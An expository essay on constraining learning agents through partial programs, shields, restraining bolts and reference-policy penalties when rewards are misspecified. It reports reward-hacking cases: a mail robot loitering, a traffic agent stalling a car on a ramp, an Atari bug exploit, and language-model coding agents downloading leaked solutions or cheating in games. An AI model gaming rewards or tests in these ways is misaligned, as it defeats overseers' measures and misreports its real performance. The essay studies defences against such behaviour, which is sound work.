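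A risk threshold gives a weaker guarantee than a proof that every completion is safe. If an agent accepts a 1 percent risk at each of 100 independent decisions, the probability that at least one goes wrong is 63 percent. The designer has to know whether a threshold applies to a single decision or to the whole run.

The model can be generated automatically here because the environment is itself a program. Nobody can generate a model of a real building this way, so a robot's designer still has to determine how long the route to the charger can become.

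### Restraining bolts

The monitor may belong to someone other than the agent's designer. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes a specification in LTLf or a related logic, using its own description of the world. The agent learns from a different description, which may have nothing in common with the authority's. For example, a robot may observe only its wheels and its map, while the authority's rule is about whether people are in the room.

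The restraining bolt changes what the agent tries to achieve without removing any actions. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general conditions, the agent can learn to conform to the specification "as much as possible". The bolt doesn't require a model of the environment, but the agent can violate the specification while learning, and may keep violating it if it conflicts with the agent's task. The every-completion argument therefore does not apply to restraining bolts.

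### In the program or beside it

A rule in the program can use any information the program stores. The designer can allow the mail robot to drive fast during deliveries but not on patrol, because the program records which activity is under way. A monitor that observes only the environment can't distinguish the two. But any change to the program may invalidate a proof about it, while a shield's proof holds for any program or learner used with it.

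Combining a shield with a partial program takes some care. Suppose a program moves a robot five steps forward and then turns it, counting the steps in a variable. If the shield replaces one of those steps with a stop, the program still counts to five and turns the robot in the wrong place. The shield keeps the robot safe, but the program no longer describes what the robot does. A program avoids this problem if it checks the robot's position before turning, or if it gets the list of safe actions before it acts.

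In an agent built on a language model, the code that carries out the model's requests is a suitable place for a monitor. In the complaints program, a check inside `pay` could reject any amount above the price of the order. The limit would then hold whatever the model wrote, even if the programmer later let the model decide the sequence of steps. Such checks are harder to write when the request is itself a program. No algorithm can determine for every script whether it will delete a given file, so the monitor has to run the script in a closed environment and check each file operation before it takes effect.

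## What a restricted policy space does when the reward is wrong

The proof that no completion of the program contains a forbidden action holds for any reward, but it covers only the actions the designer thought to forbid. The reward determines which of the remaining behaviors the agent learns. Andre and Russell saw this in the Deliver-Patrol world, where their robot learned a behavior they had not planned.

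### The robot that stayed in the mail room

Andre and Russell assumed that a robot with no mail to deliver should patrol the four places where small rewards appear. But the rewards penalized late mail so heavily that the best policy was to wait in the mail room. The program allows this even though its patrol routine always sends the robot to one of the four places. The navigation routine leaves the route to be learned, so a completion can start a trip and never leave the mail room. When mail arrives, the program's interrupt starts a delivery.

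Suppose a patrol trip earns 3, and mail that arrives during the trip waits 20 steps longer, with a penalty of 0.5 per step. Waiting for mail is then better for the agent than patrolling if the chance of mail arriving during the trip is above 30 percent.

Andre and Russell use this case to distinguish two ways of constraining an agent. Structure limits the steps a routine can take, while a subgoal specifies what the routine should achieve. They conclude that structure may give the agent more flexibility but can produce "surprising" results. In MAXQ, a navigation subtask with a pseudo-reward for arriving would learn to go to its destination, because waiting in the mail room would earn no pseudo-reward. But a subgoal constrains the agent only as well as the agent learns to achieve it, whereas structural limits hold from the first step.

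After tightening the program to prevent loitering, Andre and Russell called the new policy suboptimal, so they treated the reward as correct and their assumption about patrolling as the mistake. If the building's owner had wanted patrols for their own sake, perhaps to deter burglars, the reward would have been incomplete and the tighter program better. Their cycle of examining the learned behavior and adjusting the program can reveal the loitering, but a person still has to decide whether to correct the program or the reward.

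### Three policies and two returns

A proxy reward is the reward the agent optimizes, and the true reward measures what the designer wants. The following example gives the total of each for three mail robot policies. The proxy counts quick deliveries and prompt pickups but ignores damage.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 10 | 8 |
| Loiter | 6 | 9 |
| Crash | −50 | 12 |

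A learner that optimizes the proxy perfectly selects the policy with the highest proxy return among those the program allows.

| Program allows | Learner selects | True return |
|---|---|---|
| deliver, loiter, crash | crash | −50 |
| deliver, loiter | loiter | 6 |
| deliver | deliver | 10 |
| loiter | loiter | 6 |

Removing crash raises the true return by 56, and then removing loiter raises it by another 4. But if the designer removes loiter first, the robot still crashes.

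The last row shows how a restriction can do harm. Suppose the designer tries to prevent crashes by keeping the robot out of the offices. This also removes deliver, because the robot can no longer reach the recipients. The result is better than crashing, but no reward can now produce more than 6. The designer may not notice, because the robot would have loitered anyway under this proxy. The loss appears only when somebody corrects the reward, because the robot could then have earned 10 by delivering.

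### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. In the robot example, the proxy and true rewards rank every two policies in opposite orders, so they are unhackable only if the program allows a single policy.

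Their main theorem concerns sets with volume, meaning that the agent can change its action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay in the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This follows because a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, and so is linear in these visit counts. If two linear functions do not rise in the same direction, one rises while the other falls along some direction, and a set with volume contains policies along it.

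The set of all stochastic policies has volume, and so do the set of policies within some margin of the proxy's optimum and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting attention to well-trained agents, or to agents that rarely act at random, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, ranks the policies differently, and is not constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so a program with only two completions doesn't meet this condition. If both rewards distinguish between the two completions, they rank them either the same way or in opposite ways.

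The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may not qualify. For a problem with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues examined proxies that treat some policies as equal and otherwise keep the true order. Only two of the six pairs of deterministic policies can be made equal without making the whole reward constant.

### Deterministic and stochastic completions

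A partial program with finitely many reachable choice points has finitely many deterministic completions, so the result for finite sets applies. If completions can also randomize, the set of completions has volume in the reduced problem, whose states are the choice points. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem for ordinary MDPs, but it should carry over to the reduced problem because the return is still linear in the discounted visits to the choice points.

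Their example of a cleaning robot shows the difference. The robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A partial program for this task has three choices, each between cleaning a room and skipping it. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, equally. This proxy is unhackable over the eight deterministic completions. A completion with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward never falls.

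If the robot can randomize, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

The designer can solve this by putting the kitchen in fixed code. Every completion then earns the same extra point for the kitchen, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy no longer affects the ranking. The table also includes a proxy that rewards only the attic.

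| | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|
| All rooms optional, deterministic | unhackable | hackable |
| All rooms optional, randomized | hackable | hackable |
| Kitchen fixed, deterministic | unhackable | unhackable |
| Kitchen fixed, randomized | unhackable | hackable |

Fixed code can compensate for mistakes in the reward about anything the code already determines. This is the main benefit of a partial program when the reward is wrong, and it holds even if the agent randomizes.

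An unhackable proxy can still lead to poor results. With the kitchen fixed and only the attic rewarded, a deterministic robot has no reason to clean the bedroom, so its true return may be 2 instead of 3. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. They suggest counting only reversals in which the true returns differ by more than some margin. With a margin of 5, the program that allows only deliver and loiter would pass, because loitering lowers the true return by only 4.

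DTGolog adds a second source of error because its interpreter plans with a model, which can also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders under the same reward. In the delivery example, two models that disagree about how often Ray is in can be exploitable. The paper shows by counterexample that, even on finite policy sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee a different model that is safe to plan with. As far as general theorems go, restricting the program therefore protects less against a wrong model than against a wrong reward.

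### Serving the user inside the program

Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, ask when a user can trust an agent that pursues its own reward and perceives the world differently. They give necessary conditions and prove that a designer can always create them. Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, describe two kinds of alignment:

- Structural alignment means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that the agent also cares about.
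- Functional alignment means that the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer.

The designer first establishes structural alignment by giving the agent sensors for features that stand in for what the user cares about. The designer then sets the reward for each situation the agent can perceive to the user's expected utility in that situation, which produces functional alignment.

Suppose the user of a mail robot owns a vase worth 20, and the robot can detect bumps but not broken vases. If a bump breaks the vase 10 percent of the time, the reward for a bump should be −2. This works as long as the robot can break the vase only by bumping into something. If driving fast past the vase's shelf also breaks it 2 percent of the time, structural alignment fails, because the robot can harm the user in a way that no feature in its reward reflects. The designer can add fast driving near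 the shelf as a feature, with a reward of −0.4, or write the program so that the robot always drives slowly there. Restricting the program in this way can make alignment easier because it removes this source of harm without requiring a new feature.

The proof that alignment is always possible relies on features that can include everything the agent observes and does. The user can then have to judge a very large number of situations, as Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge. Ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024. The user's judgments also have to be right. Someone who thinks a bump never breaks the vase would set its reward to 0.

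An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximize the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent starts to learn. Shapiro and Gervasio call this the "be all you can be" guarantee. But what the agent can do depends on its program, so a perfectly aligned robot whose program allows only loitering still earns 6.

They also tested what happens when the program stays fixed and only the reward changes. Icarus, their programming language for agents, has choice points whose options the agent learns to rank. In a simulated freeway program, the first rule applies the emergency brake if a collision is imminent, and later rules offer choices such as changing lanes or slowing down. They trained four drivers with this program:

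- The airport driver wanted to keep to its target speed.
- The safe driver wanted to keep its distance in time from the cars ahead and behind.
- The goldfish driver wanted to avoid all maneuvers, as if it had a fishbowl on board.
- The reckless driver earned rewards for near misses and lost reward for leaving its target speed.

The four drivers learned very different behavior. Even the reckless one could not simply run into the car in front, because the program applied its emergency rule before giving the agent any choice. Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that designers can give Icarus agents any reward, since the program defines what is legal.

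The experiment shows that a program can rule out one harm even when the reward encourages it, but the reward still influences every harm the program leaves possible. The braking rule covers only the car in front, so the reckless driver could still cut in ahead of a faster car and had a reason to do it. The result also depends on a simulated emergency brake that slows the car instantly, by exactly as much as needed, which no real brake can do.

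### More capable agents and worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied agents' optimization power, which they define as the effective search space of policies. It depends on the size of the network, the amount of training, the precision of actions and the quality of observations. They tested nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations (traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game).

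In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these it fell suddenly at some level of capability. In one traffic simulation, the proxy reward used average speed instead of average commute time. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the other cars wouldn't have to slow down.

As an invented example, suppose 20 cars each have 1,000 meters to travel, and one of them is on a ramp. If that car merges, all 20 drive at 18 meters per second and need about 56 seconds. If it waits, the other 19 drive at 20 meters per second, and the proxy, average speed, rises to 19. But if the waiting car takes 1,000 seconds to finish, the average trip lasts 97.5 seconds.

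Pan and colleagues also rounded the traffic agent's actions to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. This is their closest test to a restricted program because rounding removes actions, but it removes them whether or not they are harmful. A program could instead target the problem directly, for example by requiring the car to merge whenever there is a safe gap.

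Smaller policy spaces were not always better. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks maneuvered better, survived longer and scored more points, so the proxy and true rewards both rose. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, which also counted as survival.

### Removing actions from language-model agents

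More recent experiments test restrictions on agents built from language models. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes the opposite change, in which designers give an agent tools such as search engines and browsers. It calls the resulting failures tool-call hacking, because the agent's tool calls influence the information used to compute its reward.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents with tools exploit flaws in their tasks. Hardening the environments reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 after). Of the individual changes, protecting the evaluation better reduced exploits the most, by 41.5 percent, and reducing access to files reduced them by 36.9 percent.

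Reducing file access is the measure most like removing options from a partial program. The success rate barely changed, which suggests that the agents did not need the actions they lost and that, in this case, the designers removed bad policies without removing many good ones. But in tests like this, designers can count only the exploits they know how to detect.

Telling an agent not to take an action constrains it less than removing the action, because the agent can still take it at any later step. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When a model's memory persisted from one game to the next, cheating tended to recur once it had started.

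Developers also restrict agents during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of models, describes coding agents that passed tests by finding existing solutions. One agent tried to download the relevant file from GitHub. Another looked up newer versions of a software package because it expected them to contain the fix. The developers cut the training environments off from the network and removed leaked solutions. They then had a "hack agent" search for remaining leaks, such as cached copies of the finished project. They used its findings to tighten the restrictions and ran it again.

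This is the cycle Andre and Russell proposed, except that an agent does part of the inspection. The people designing the restrictions also have a clearer standard here than in the mail room, because a test of programming skill obviously should not reward copying a solution.

### Staying near a reference policy

A designer can also restrict an agent softly by penalizing it for moving away from a reference policy known to behave acceptably. This is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model learns from a reward model trained on human judgments. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the method to image generators, gives the best solution under the penalty as

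p(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference policy, R the proxy reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the mail robot picks one of its three policies at random each day, with reference probabilities of 90 percent for deliver, 9 percent for loiter and 1 percent for crash.

| | Deliver | Loiter | Crash | True return |
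|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| β = 5 | 87.2% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 8.3 |
| β = 1 | 53.2% | 14.5% | 32.3% | −10.0 |
| β = 1, program excludes crash | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0% | 9.1 |

The penalty slows the move toward crashing but never rules out a crash. At β = 1, a program that excludes crash raises the true return from −10.0 to 9.1. A penalty five times as strong raises it to 8.3 but leaves a 2.2 percent chance of a crash each day. The two methods also work well together, since the program rules out the known disaster and the penalty limits the rest.

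*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is too restrictive, and instead defines hacking relative to the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarizes the framework. The proxy must correlate with the true reward (with coefficient r) on the states and actions the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if an agent that optimizes the proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

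By this definition the robot's reward isn't a proxy, since its correlation with the true reward is about −0.9 under the reference policy above. The definition excludes cases in which the reward was bad from the start, so a designer can't use it for those cases.

The method based on this framework, ORPO, penalizes the χ² divergence between how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state and action. The penalty's weight is λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. If σ is 2, a correlation of 0.6 gives λ = 1.6 and a correlation of 0.95 gives λ = 0.62, so a better proxy lets the agent depart further from the reference policy. With this λ, the penalized objective is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The divergence is infinite if the agent does anything the reference policy never does, so the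 penalty acts like a program that forbids everything outside the reference policy's experience.

Whether any penalty weight λ can work depends on the proxy returns of the good policies and the hacks, and on their distances from the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy has a proxy return of 5, a truly better policy has a proxy return of 8 at distance 2, and a hack has a proxy return of 20 at distance 4. The better policy beats the safe one only if 8 − 2λ > 5, so λ must be below 1.5. It beats the hack only if 8 − 2λ > 20 − 4λ, so λ must be above 6. No λ satisfies both. If the hack's proxy return were 9 instead, any λ between 0.5 and 1.5 would work.

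*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked this condition in four small grid worlds, training a safe, a hacking and a truly good policy in each with ten random seeds. With the KL divergence and one type of policy, a suitable penalty existed for every seed in one world and for none in the other three. With another type of policy, it existed for 40 percent of the seeds in one world, 50 percent in another and none in the remaining two. The test is small and ranks finished policies instead of training agents with the penalty, but it shows that sometimes no suitable penalty exists.

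A partial program can exclude policies by criteria other than distance, so it can rule out the hack at distance 4 and leave the better policy available, provided that the designer can describe the hack in code. In the robot example, the designer must know that crashes are possible and which actions cause them. A penalty requires less knowledge because it penalizes all unfamiliar behavior, including improvements. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also criticizes the KL penalty for limiting how much the policy can learn, and instead steers training toward policies for which the proxy is accurate.

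### A safeguard or a cover

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimization, unless they give up optimizing rewards altogether. This supports partial programs as a safeguard. People can often say what an agent must never do more easily than they can assign a number to everything it might do. A restriction also gives a second chance to catch a mistake. If a designer overlooks a danger 10 percent of the time in the reward and 10 percent of the time in the program, and these errors are independent, the designer overlooks it in both only 1 percent of the time. But the same person usually writes both, and someone who never thought of a danger will leave it out of both.

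The opposing view is that a restriction can hide a bad reward. Suppose the mail robot's program at first allows only deliveries. It works well, and the designer concludes that the reward is sound. A later version allows waiting in the mail room, and the next allows faster driving, which makes crashes possible. The proxy return rises from 8 to 9 to 12, while the true return falls from 10 to 6 to −50. Adding options never lowers the best achievable proxy return, but the policy that achieves it can have a lower true return. A designer who monitors only the proxy would see an improvement each time.

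*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern. With an ordinary learned reward, a language model trained under the KL penalty did much better than one trained without it, which moved far from the reference and performed poorly. Both runs used the same reward, so the penalty had been limiting the damage from the reward's errors. The researchers then trained a pessimistic reward model, designed not to overestimate unfamiliar answers. With that reward, a model could move far from the reference, which the penalty had prevented, and still perform well.

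*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also corrects the reward, and proves that the corrected reward is unhackable relative to only two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the corrected reward. This is a useful check before replacing one with the other, but it doesn't cover any other policy that a looser program might allow.

The two views are compatible if the designer uses different programs for testing and for deployment. An agent with few restrictions in a simulator can expose errors in the reward with little harm, as the hack agent did for MiMo, while a tightly restricted agent works in the real environment. The designer can then repeat the simulator test whenever the deployed program gains an option. The simulator has to include the relevant harm, however, so a simulated office without a vase would reveal nothing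 about the shelf.
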